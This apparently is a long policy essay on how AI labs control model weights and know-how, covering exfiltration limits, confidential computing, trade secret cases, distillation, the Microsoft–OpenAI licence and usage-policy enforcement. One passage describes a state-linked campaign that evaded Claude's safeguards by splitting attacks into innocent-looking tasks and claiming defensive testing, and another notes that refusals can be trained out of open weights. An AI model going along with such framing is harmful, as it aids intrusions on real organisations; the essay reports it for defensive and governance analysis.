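Copying the whole 2-terabyte file over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take about 4.4 hours, so someone who started in the evening could finish before the office opened. If the lab limits outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of that speed, the same copy takes about 18.5 days.

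The limit is useful only if someone is watching for unusual traffic and can cut it off. It also restricts how many customers the lab can serve. If each customer's answer arrives at 400 characters a second, 10 megabits per second is enough for about 3,000 customers at a time, and the large labs have many millions of customers. They therefore have to treat the systems that answer customers differently from those that only store or train models.

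Slowing the connection does almost nothing to keep know-how inside the lab. Two thousand pages of technical documents, at 100 kilobytes a page, come to 200 megabytes, which someone could send out in under three minutes even at the lower speed.

### When the weights sit in a partner's data centre

Labs run many of their models on cloud companies' computers. Those companies' staff maintain the machines and may have administrative powers over them, but they don't have to follow the lab's own approval rules. Labs can address this by contract. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including protections against insiders, multiple reviewers for code changes, and records of who used what. It still depends on those partners to apply the controls honestly and report any failures.

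Confidential computing reduces that dependence. Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or moving across a network, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an administrator of the machine might then be able to read them. With confidential computing, the chip keeps the decrypted weights in a sealed part of its memory that the machine's owner cannot read. The process has four steps.

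1. The lab encrypts the weights, sends them to the partner and keeps the key.
2. The partner's chip opens a sealed area and loads the program that will run the model.
3. The chip produces a signed statement of which hardware and software it is running. This is called attestation.
4. The lab checks the statement against a list of approved systems. If it matches, the lab sends the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside the sealed area.

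The partner can then supply electricity, cooling and network connections for a model it cannot copy. If the approved program only accepts questions and returns answers, the partner's administrators have no command for exporting the model file. The lab could also withhold the key from a machine that is in the wrong country or runs altered software.

The lab still has to trust the company that designed the chip, and the partner can always switch the machines off. The technique also does not limit what the partner does with the answers. Most importantly, a partner whose licence entitles it to a copy of the weights can still insist on a readable one.

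### Dividing up know-how

A lab cannot make its researchers forget what they know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means letting each person learn only what their own work requires. An employee who leaves or talks too freely can then give away only part of a method.

Their study proposes five "insight security levels" to match RAND's five kinds of attacker. The first two largely extend ordinary company practice. The third adds formal classification of secrets, separate networks and controls on insiders. The top two would require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

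The paper leaves each lab to decide which ideas to protect this way, and the drawbacks are a good reason to choose few. Researchers make progress partly by hearing about one another's failed experiments, and many would refuse to work under the strictest rules. Compartmentalisation can also make a board's job harder. Tasha McCauley learned of Microsoft's unapproved test in India because an employee had heard about it and asked her. In a strictly divided company, fewer people would know enough to alert the board.

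### Trade secrets and California's ban on non-competes

In many places an employer can have staff sign a non-compete agreement, which forbids them to join a rival for a period after leaving. By the end of that period, some of what they know will be out of date. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their competitors are based, does not enforce such agreements against employees, so labs there rely on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law instead.

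A company suing under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has to show that the information was a trade secret, that it took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it through improper means. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, shows how a company can use its security records to meet the second requirement. When xAI sued OpenAI, it cited its limits on who could see the code for its Grok model, its monitoring of unusual downloads, and departing employees' signed certificates that they had returned everything.

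Some states recognise "inevitable disclosure", a doctrine that lets a judge act against a former employee whose new job is so similar to the old one that they are bound to use the old employer's secrets. California's courts reject it because it would in effect restore non-competes. Liability there also requires someone to improperly acquire, disclose or use a secret, not just possess it. A lab whose head of training takes the same job at a competitor may therefore have no claim until one of these things happens.

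The rule has advantages for anyone worried about misuse. Dario Amodei and his colleagues could leave OpenAI over its direction and start Anthropic without waiting out a non-compete. Employees who object to what their lab is doing can also threaten to resign more credibly because they can work elsewhere.

Trade secret law also has little to do with a board's reasons for refusing a use. A court considers whether someone misappropriated valuable information, not whether the new employer's products are dangerous. If a former researcher relies only on general skill and published work, the lab has no trade secret case, whatever the researcher builds.

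### The case against Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). The documents contained know-how about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, but no model weights.

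Ding was also discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding his own Chinese AI company while still employed by Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. In December 2023, about 19 months after the first uploads, he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

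A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. Chhabria upheld the theft counts, although Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* says he found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft. If so, it is concerning that Ding kept both the files and his job for so long.

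On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. The fine is $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), but $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

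In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Ding's company Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. Sanctions can put pressure on companies that a California court could not easily reach, but Google had no power to impose them, and they do not undo what anyone has learned from the documents.

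### xAI's suits over departing staff

Xuechen Li, one of xAI's first engineers, resigned in the summer of 2025 after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI sued him that August. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's allegations that he quit three days after selling about $7 million of company shares and later admitted in writing to taking secrets and trying to hide it.

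xAI quickly won a temporary order that barred Li from working at OpenAI until it had confirmed the deletion of its information. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. The FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and told him that he was the subject of a criminal investigation. That complicated xAI's own suit, because Li could invoke his right not to incriminate himself.

This was about as much as a lab trying to contain its know-how could get from the law. xAI had evidence of copied files and acted before Li started his new job. Its success then weakened its case against OpenAI, as Beck Reed Riden point out. Since Li never worked there, xAI could not plausibly argue that OpenAI had used his knowledge.

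xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, citing eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it did "not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", in words quoted by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI tried again with more detail about how OpenAI had recruited Li. On 15 June she dismissed the case for good, finding that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any secrets in a presentation he gave during his recruitment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Her ruling did not decide xAI's separate case against Li.

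Even if the case had gone ahead, xAI would have struggled to prove that OpenAI had used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden compares the case with an earlier dispute between two makers of self-driving cars, WeRide and AllRide. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed it independently in that time. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide. A judge granted an injunction on this evidence.

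An AI lab that uses a stolen training method seldom leaves visible traces. All the labs improve quickly, so a sudden advance proves little, and their own researchers cannot fully explain how a model produces its answers. To connect the stolen method with a better model, a plaintiff would need the defendant's internal records, but it has to present a plausible case before a court will order their release.

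### Distillation

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it needs neither the lab's weights nor its staff. Answers that include the reasoning steps are especially valuable, because the second model can learn the steps as well as the result. A lab distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which outsiders normally can't see.

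In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Earlier that month OpenAI had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was continuing to distil American models, including OpenAI's.

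DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when Nature published its paper on the R1 model. The company said it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it had collected included text written by OpenAI's models. That reply does not address the 2026 accusations. Critics of Anthropic pointed out that it had trained its own models on other people's work and had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. This is a fair complaint about consistency, but it is not evidence about whether the copying took place.

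Limits on outgoing data don't help here, because the lab sells the answers. At 8 kilobytes each, 16 million answers would total 128 gigabytes, about a sixteenth of the size of the 2-terabyte model. The accounts averaged only about 700 answers each, which an honest business could easily exceed. Labs therefore look for patterns across many accounts, such as repeated questions on the same narrow skills. They close the accounts they identify, check new customers more carefully and share warning signs with other companies. The developer still keeps the answers it collected before a ban.

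Labs also hide part of what a model produces. Since September 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models have shown users a summary of their reasoning instead of the full text, partly to keep competitors from training distilled models on it. This also prevents customers from checking each step and makes it harder for outside researchers to study how the models reason.

DeepSeek's R1 paper indicates how much ability can transfer under favourable conditions. The company trained a much smaller model, based on Alibaba's Qwen, on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that R1 had worked through. The smaller model scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%, and 62.1% on a test of graduate-level science, against R1's 71.5%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it scored 47% on the mathematics competition.

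DeepSeek owned both the teacher model and the data, and the tests were similar to the tasks it had trained for. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had found imitation less effective. Models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but gained little on tasks that those answers did not cover. The two results are compatible if distillation transfers practised skills well and broad knowledge poorly.

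Neither result measures what the three companies gained from Claude. Anthropic counted only exchanges, and the 150,000 it attributed to DeepSeek are fewer than a fifth of the examples in the R1 experiment. That many exchanges could have improved particular skills, but would probably not have been enough to reproduce a frontier model. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have improved a model considerably more. A board should care about even a partial copy, because the new owner decides which requests the copy refuses.

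### Transfers that the chief executive has approved

Suppose a chief executive agrees to give the lab's best model to a company they partly own. An engineer requests the weights, citing the agreement. The second approver, who also works for the chief executive, sees a legitimate business purpose and approves the request. Security staff schedule the transfer and lift the limit on outgoing data, and the file is copied out in 4.4 hours. If the company uses confidential computing, the lab adds the company's machines to the approved list and sends them the key.

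Trade secret law is unlikely to help either. Someone who receives information with the company's permission has not obtained it by improper means. The directors would therefore have to show that the chief executive had no authority to give that permission and that the venture knew this. A venture that wanted to distil the model could ask to be exempted from the usual account checks.

The directors could change this by requiring their own approval before any copy of the weights goes to another company, and by having the security chief report every such request directly to them. They could then check what the chief executive had told them against the two-party system's records.

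## 2025 and 2026: what investors and cloud partners may do with a lab's models

A board that must approve every copy of a model's weights can still lose control of the model to a company that already holds a licence. The most important such licence is Microsoft's from OpenAI, which the two companies rewrote in October 2025 and again in April 2026. The best public evidence of the new terms is the companies' own summaries, which omit details that would decide a dispute.

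### The AGI clause before October 2025

OpenAI used to tell the public that its directors would decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences "only apply to pre-AGI technology", as VentureBeat reported. In 2023 the companies privately agreed on a narrower test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The 2019 definition had concerned the work a system could do. The Information reported the 2023 agreement in December 2024, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a summary of that report. Under the 2023 test, directors who wanted to withhold a dangerous model would have had to argue that it could make $100 billion, possibly before OpenAI had sold any access to it.

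The clause caused conflict as the models improved. Altman believed that OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could achieve it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Futurism summarises. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. A declaration would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's future products and freed OpenAI from its largest commercial obligation. With so much money at stake, even directors who declared AGI purely for safety reasons would have looked as if they were bargaining.

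OpenAI gave up its sole power to declare AGI when it needed Microsoft's approval to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. On 11 September 2025 the companies signed a memorandum that gave them 45 days to settle the final terms, according to court papers reviewed by GeekWire. They announced the result on 28 October, two days after the period ended. Microsoft supported the conversion and afterwards held about 27% of the new corporation, worth roughly $135 billion.

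### The terms of October 2025

According to OpenAI's summary (2025), Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its research rights last through 2030 or until an independent expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

| Item | Does it count as research? |
|---|---|
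| Confidential methods used to develop models and systems | Yes |
| Models intended only for internal deployment or research | Yes |
| Model architecture | No |
| Model weights | No |
| Inference code, which runs a finished model | No |
| Fine-tuning code | No |
| Intellectual property in data-centre hardware and software | No |

Microsoft keeps its rights to everything that does not count as research, presumably through 2032. The shorter research period protects less than it appears to, because Microsoft could still use the weights, the inference code and the fine-tuning code to retrain a model for a purpose that OpenAI never considered.

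The classification is also ambiguous, which matters a great deal for a model that a board wants to keep inside the lab. A model is, for practical purposes, its weights and architecture, yet internal models count as research while weights and architecture do not. OpenAI joined the two lists with the words "beyond that", which may mean that the second list applies only to models it has released or plans to release. In notes on his website, Lockwood also found the distinction unclear.

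The panel can only verify a declaration of AGI that OpenAI has already made. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that nobody outside knew how the panel would work or what definition of AGI it would use. If the panel agreed with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its research rights, its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models and products, and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API (the interface that lets other companies' software use the models). Microsoft would also stop receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20%. But it could keep using the models through 2032, including the one the panel had just recognised as AGI.

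The summary does not explain what the "safety guardrails" are or who decides whether they are appropriate. If OpenAI's directors decide, the phrase could give them real influence over how Microsoft uses the most capable models, but if Microsoft decides, the phrase adds little to Microsoft's existing safety policies.

OpenAI did obtain one clear exclusion, which gives Microsoft no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware, presumably including the device it is developing with Jony Ive. Microsoft was evidently willing to accept a limit on a whole category of technology. However, OpenAI used this exclusion to protect a future product, and the summary contains no similar exclusion for a use its directors might consider harmful.

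The companies also agreed that OpenAI may publish the weights only of models that meet "requisite capability criteria", which they did not disclose. If the criteria rule out the most capable models, they protect Microsoft from competing with free versions of them. As a side effect, they would also prevent OpenAI from making a release it could not undo, but a future board could not count on Microsoft to enforce a commercial term for that reason.

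### Microsoft's freedom to build AGI itself

Since October 2025 Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. It may use OpenAI's technology to do so, but the resulting models are subject to limits on computing power until OpenAI declares AGI. OpenAI described those limits as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. If they are ceilings, they would not have stopped Microsoft from training a model as large as any that existed then.

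This permission could move more of OpenAI's technology beyond its board's control than any single product would. If Microsoft's researchers read about a new training method under the research rights and used it in their own model, Microsoft's directors would decide who could use that model and for what. OpenAI's directors could object only if Microsoft had broken the contract, and they might not be able to tell which ideas had come from their lab. When the research rights end, Microsoft's researchers will still know what they learned.

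Microsoft is already developing its own models. On an earnings call on 29 April 2026, Nadella described a speech-to-text model and an image generator that the company had built (Microsoft, 2026, transcript). Both are narrower than OpenAI's main models, and he did not say whether either used OpenAI's methods.

### February 2026: Amazon invests in OpenAI

In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, nearly four times what Microsoft had put in since 2019. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that, under the deal, OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips and Amazon's cloud business would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action.

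OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement on 27 February, the day of the announcement. They said that Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and that Amazon's investment did not change the October terms (OpenAI, 2026). They also said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it stayed the same, but they again published neither.

The statement shows how an exclusive licence can limit the number of companies that run a lab's models. Azure remained the only host for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests. If Amazon brought in a customer for such a service, that customer's requests would still go to a model on Microsoft's computers. Frontier would also stay on Azure. Microsoft wanted these terms to sell cloud services, but a board worried about copies of the weights would also have had some reason to favour them.

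Exclusivity also meant that OpenAI could not sell Amazon the same licence Microsoft had. A new investor's rights depend partly on what the lab has already promised others, and in February 2026 Microsoft's earlier contract still took priority.

### April 2026: fixed dates replace AGI

Two months later the companies gave up most of these exclusive terms. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft's licence to its models and products would continue through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. OpenAI may now serve all its products through any cloud company, although Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner and normally receives new products first. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share, but OpenAI will continue to pay one to Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit.

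Willison and Foley both took that phrase to mean the AGI clause was gone. The phrase covers only OpenAI's payments, but the other changes support their conclusion, because AGI now affects very little else.

| What verified AGI would have ended under the October 2025 terms | Position since April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to models and products | The licence is already non-exclusive |
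| Azure's exclusive right to host the API | OpenAI can use any cloud company |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | They continue through 2030 whatever happens, up to the limit |
| Microsoft's research rights | Not mentioned |

The public text does not establish whether the research rights or the expert panel survive. The companies called the new deal an amendment, and terms that an amendment doesn't change normally stay in force. On that basis, Microsoft probably still has research rights through 2030, and a panel could still end them early. But the companies also said they were simplifying the partnership, and a panel whose only remaining job was to end the research rights would be an obvious thing to remove. They also did not mention the exclusion for consumer hardware, the limits on computing power or the safety guardrails.

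On the earnings call two days after the announcement, Nadella told an analyst that Microsoft had a frontier model, royalty free, "with all the IP rights" until 2032, and that "we fully plan to exploit it". Taken literally, "all" would include the research rights, which were due to end by 2030 under the October terms. But his comments do not settle the matter, because he was giving investors a quick summary and lawyers would put little weight on it against the contract itself.

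The call gives a better idea of how Microsoft uses its licence. Microsoft had more than 20 million paid subscriptions to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its main workplace assistant, which offers models from several companies. Nadella said Microsoft was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and cut their costs. For example, it had changed how a research assistant adjusts its reasoning to the complexity of a request. OpenAI's directors would probably welcome such improvements, but the changes show that Microsoft adapts the technology for itself. A customer with ordinary hosted access could do that only within limits set by the lab.

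Free use may also make Microsoft harder to supervise. A company that pays royalties usually has to report its sales, which can give the lab a rough idea of where its technology is going. Now that Microsoft pays nothing for additional uses, OpenAI may have lost that information, unless the contract requires reports for another reason.

The April terms give OpenAI's directors more choice of partners. They can license models to another company and restrict its uses before signing. Each new licence could also give another company the weights, so the directors would have to balance the extra income against the extra exposure.

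OpenAI also has some bargaining power over Microsoft, which would be reluctant to start a dispute with such a large customer. Foley reports that OpenAI's commitments made up 45%, or about $281 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders.

### An invented example: a dangerous model in 2028

Suppose that OpenAI trains a model in 2028 and finds in testing that it can plan and carry out attacks on power grids. The directors decide the model is too dangerous to share. They let a small team study it inside the lab but refuse to release it as a product. Microsoft learns of the model and asks to use it.

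Under the original terms, the directors could keep the model from Microsoft on their own authority if they could honestly say it was AGI. But a model can be extremely dangerous in one field without outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The licence would probably cover such a model, since the contract then ran through 2030 and its known exception was for AGI, not danger. The $100 billion test would have helped even less, because OpenAI could not lawfully sell the ability to damage power grids.

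Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft would have rights to the model in 2028 even if the lab kept it internal, unless the panel had verified AGI by then. Those rights would last through 2030 if internal models count entirely as research, or through 2032 if the weights count separately.

Verification would help the directors only if internal models count entirely as research. Microsoft's rights to the model would then end as soon as the panel agreed that OpenAI had reached AGI. The directors would need to show the panel's experts the dangerous model, or detailed evidence about it, and Microsoft would keep its rights while the experts deliberated. If the weights count separately from research, Microsoft would keep its rights to them even after the panel agreed, because its model licence now includes AGI.

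The outcome under the April 2026 terms depends on what happened to the research rights.

| Terms | If the model is not AGI | If the model is AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Microsoft's licence probably covers it | The directors can declare AGI and withhold it |
| October 2025 | Microsoft has rights through 2030 or 2032 | Once the panel agrees, Microsoft loses its rights if internal models count entirely as research, and otherwise keeps them through 2032 |
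| April 2026, if the research rights survive | Same as October 2025 | Same as October 2025, if the panel survives too |
| April 2026, if the research rights have ended | Microsoft has rights through 2032 if "models" includes internal ones, and otherwise has none | Same as for a model that is not AGI |

The last row shows the best possible result for the directors. If Microsoft's licence now covers only released models and products, the directors can keep a dangerous model from Microsoft by not releasing it, without needing a declaration, a panel or a definition of AGI. The companies' wording allows this interpretation but gives no particular reason to believe it.

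Even if Microsoft has a clear right to use the model, OpenAI might not have to hand it over. A licence protects Microsoft from a claim that it used the technology without permission, but a duty to deliver is a separate promise. The summaries contain no delivery schedule, so OpenAI might have to supply the weights when it finishes a model, when it releases one or whenever Microsoft asks. If OpenAI breached the contract by refusing, Microsoft could seek damages or ask a court to order delivery, and a judge would have to decide how much the danger mattered.

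The location of the weights could matter as much as the contract. If OpenAI had trained the model on Azure, the weights might already be in one of Microsoft's data centres. Confidential computing could keep Microsoft's administrators from reading them, but OpenAI would have to set that up before training began. Directors who expect to withhold a model in 2028 need to know well in advance where their lab will train it and who will hold the encryption keys.

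Microsoft might agree with the directors. Its executives would not want to be responsible for attacks on power grids, and they could accept a promise of safer models later. OpenAI's board would face a harder case if Microsoft considered a model safe enough to sell.

### How much power the board lost

Before October 2025, OpenAI's directors could withhold an AGI system from Microsoft without anyone else's approval. They have since lost that power, which applied to the most capable systems, where a refusal could matter most. The published terms include no power to withhold a model because it is dangerous.

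Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, makes a related criticism of OpenAI's restructuring. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, which summarizes a podcast interview with him, reports his view that the public suffered a "poignant loss" when the nonprofit gave up exclusive control over AGI. But he also thinks that the attorneys general of California and Delaware won major concessions on safety and oversight, and that the final structure is much better than the one OpenAI first proposed.

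One argument for the new terms is that the old clause was hard to use. The companies disagreed about whether AGI was near, and a declaration would probably have led to a lawsuit over the definition. Another is that the clause rewarded OpenAI financially for declaring AGI, which is a poor incentive for a decision that is supposed to be about safety. With fixed dates, neither company gains or loses billions of dollars depending on whether its scientists call a model AGI.

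Both companies said they valued this certainty. OpenAI wrote of "greater predictability", and Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors that predictable payments through 2030 were "a real positive for us". The directors also benefit, because they know the licence to models and products will end after 2032 unless they agree to extend it. Under the old clause, they could not have known whether a declaration would hold up in court.

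The companies could, however, have fixed the payments and the end date while still letting OpenAI's board withhold a model that failed agreed safety tests. Microsoft would have objected that the board might abuse this power for commercial advantage, but the independent panel that was supposed to check a declaration of AGI could have checked this decision too. Unless the unpublished guardrails do something similar, the directors gave up a power that was hard to use and got no equivalent power in return.

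### Amazon's and Google's rights in Anthropic

Anthropic also depends on large cloud companies for money and computing power, but gave its early cloud investors a different kind of deal. Amazon committed $8 billion between September 2023 and November 2024 for a minority stake in non-voting shares. Court filings that became public in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could not own more than 15%. Google had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Anthropic has sold many more shares since then, so those percentages apply only to early 2025.

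Non-voting shares keep an investor from electing directors, but they do not by themselves protect a lab's technology. Microsoft also had no votes at OpenAI, but it had approval rights and a licence. A cap on Google's stake limits how much of Anthropic it can own but does not affect what Google may do with Claude.

The commercial agreements matter more for that purpose. Amazon and Google host Claude on their clouds and sell access to it. When Anthropic announced its deals with Amazon, it described hosting, training on Amazon's chips and early access for Amazon's customers to some ways of customising Claude. It did not announce anything like the licence that lets Microsoft use OpenAI's technology in Microsoft's own products and research. Amazon and Google need Claude's weights on their machines to provide the service, but if they may only host Claude, they may not use the weights for anything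 else. They would also have to apply the security controls that Anthropic requires of hosts.

Some know-how can still reach an investor through ordinary engineering work. Anthropic's engineers have helped Amazon develop its Trainium chips, and doing that well means explaining what their models need from the hardware. Amazon can then sell the improved chips to anyone, including OpenAI, which agreed in February 2026 to buy a large amount of Trainium capacity. This resembles the worry about Altman's proposed chip company, except that Anthropic chose to work with Amazon as a supplier, and its executives are not known to own the chip business.

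Microsoft now sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its Foundry service. Nadella said on the April call that the number of customers using both had doubled in a quarter, and gave the example of creating a spreadsheet with Anthropic's Opus and checking it with OpenAI's Codex. Customers may see little difference between the two labs' models, but Microsoft's rights to them may differ. It has a licence to OpenAI's technology through 2032. If it has only a sales and hosting agreement for Claude, Anthropic's directors could refuse to supply the next model when that agreement allowed, and Microsoft would have no research rights to rely on instead.

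### SB OAI Japan

A lab can also share ownership of the company that uses its technology. OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank each own half of SB OAI Japan, a joint venture they announced in February 2025 and launched that November. It sells Crystal intelligence, a package of AI tools for large businesses, in Japan. In the February announcement, SoftBank said its group would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products.

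A half-owner can usually block a major decision but cannot force one through. OpenAI could therefore probably stop the venture from entering a line of business that OpenAI's board disliked, if the venture's rules left that decision to the owners. In day-to-day sales, however, a manager could sign a lawful contract with a customer that OpenAI's directors would have refused, and the directors might never hear of it.

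OpenAI would keep more control if the venture only resold hosted access than if it ran customised models on SoftBank's computers. In either case, OpenAI earns money from the venture's sales, and SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors. OpenAI's directors would be deciding whether to refuse a customer who was profitable for both companies.

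## 2024 to 2026: limits on what customers and governments may do with models

Most of a lab's customers have no licence like Microsoft's. They buy hosted access and accept a usage policy, which typically bans uses such as weapons development, fraud and covert tracking of individuals. The policy can ban lawful uses as well as illegal ones, so it is a board's main tool against a customer whose plans break no law. But it works only if the lab can see what customers are doing and cut off their access.

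### How a lab enforces its policy

An anonymous user in another country is rarely worth suing, so the policy's most useful term is the one that lets the lab close an account immediately.

Labs check who their customers are before giving them access. An ordinary user may need only a phone number and a payment card. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some developers for government identification before they could build software on its most advanced models. People can get around these checks by using a stolen identity or buying access from someone who has passed them.

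Labs use classifiers, which are AI models that scan requests and answers for banned uses. Banned requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a lab handles 10 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 95% of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones will flag 950 bad conversations and about 50,000 good ones. If the lab banned everyone it flagged, it would ban more than 50 innocent users for each guilty one.

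A second check makes it much more likely that a flagged conversation is a bad one. If another classifier is equally accurate and makes different mistakes, it will flag about 900 of the bad conversations and only 250 of the innocent ones. Staff can then look at the accounts involved, since a pattern over several weeks is better evidence than a single request.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that had got past these defences for a while. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The operators split the attacks into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was running defensive tests for a security company. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts and warned the victims.

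### When the model runs somewhere else

A lab has less control when someone else runs the model.

| Where the model runs | Who can see the requests | What the lab can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own service | The lab | Block requests or close the account |
| A reseller, such as a cloud company | Usually the reseller | Ask the reseller to act, or stop supplying it |
| A classified government network | The government and its cleared contractors | Complain, or withhold the next version |
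| The customer's own machines, after an open release | The customer | Sue, if it finds out |

Amazon tells customers of its Bedrock service that the labs whose models it sells cannot see customers' requests. Businesses want that privacy, but it means a lab has to rely on Amazon to detect misuse.

A lab may be unable to see how its model is used on a classified network. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that a lawyer for Anthropic told a court in March 2026 that the company cannot stop, change or turn off a model the military is using, or see what the military does with it. The lawyer was answering a claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own software. If the lawyer was right, Anthropic could learn of a forbidden use only if someone told it.

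A model trained to refuse to help choose targets will still refuse on a classified network, unless the lab has supplied a more permissive version. In June 2025, Anthropic released models for national security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its refusals with further training.

### Llama and the Chinese military

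Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models. Its terms for Llama 2, released in July 2023, banned military use, warfare and espionage.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had ignored Meta's ban on military use of its models. The researchers included staff of two institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's army. In a paper published that June, they described fine-tuning a mid-sized version of Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. Meta said that any use by China's army was unauthorised.

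Meta had no account to close, no record of the requests and little prospect of suing a Chinese military institute. The practical harm was probably small, because the researchers had fine-tuned the model on only about 100,000 military dialogues and it was already out of date. Meta also argued that one old American model hardly mattered when China was investing heavily in its own. Even if that is true of Llama 2, the licence would be equally hard to enforce for a stronger model.

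Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The companies it named included Lockheed Martin and Palantir, which supplies data software to the military. Until then the ban had mainly restricted companies like these, which have lawyers, a reputation and assets that a court could reach, and Meta could exempt them by changing its written terms. It could not enforce the ban against the researchers who had already downloaded the weights.

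### OpenAI and Google drop their military bans

OpenAI's usage policy listed "military and warfare" among its banned uses until 10 January 2024, when the company removed those words. It still barred customers from using its services to harm people or develop weapons. After the news site The Intercept noticed the change, OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, and mentioned a project with the Pentagon's research agency to secure widely used software. In December 2024 the company agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

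Google had made its promise under pressure from thousands of employees who protested in 2018 against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. It let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed both commitments on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, whose company had asked Google for an ethics board in 2014, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

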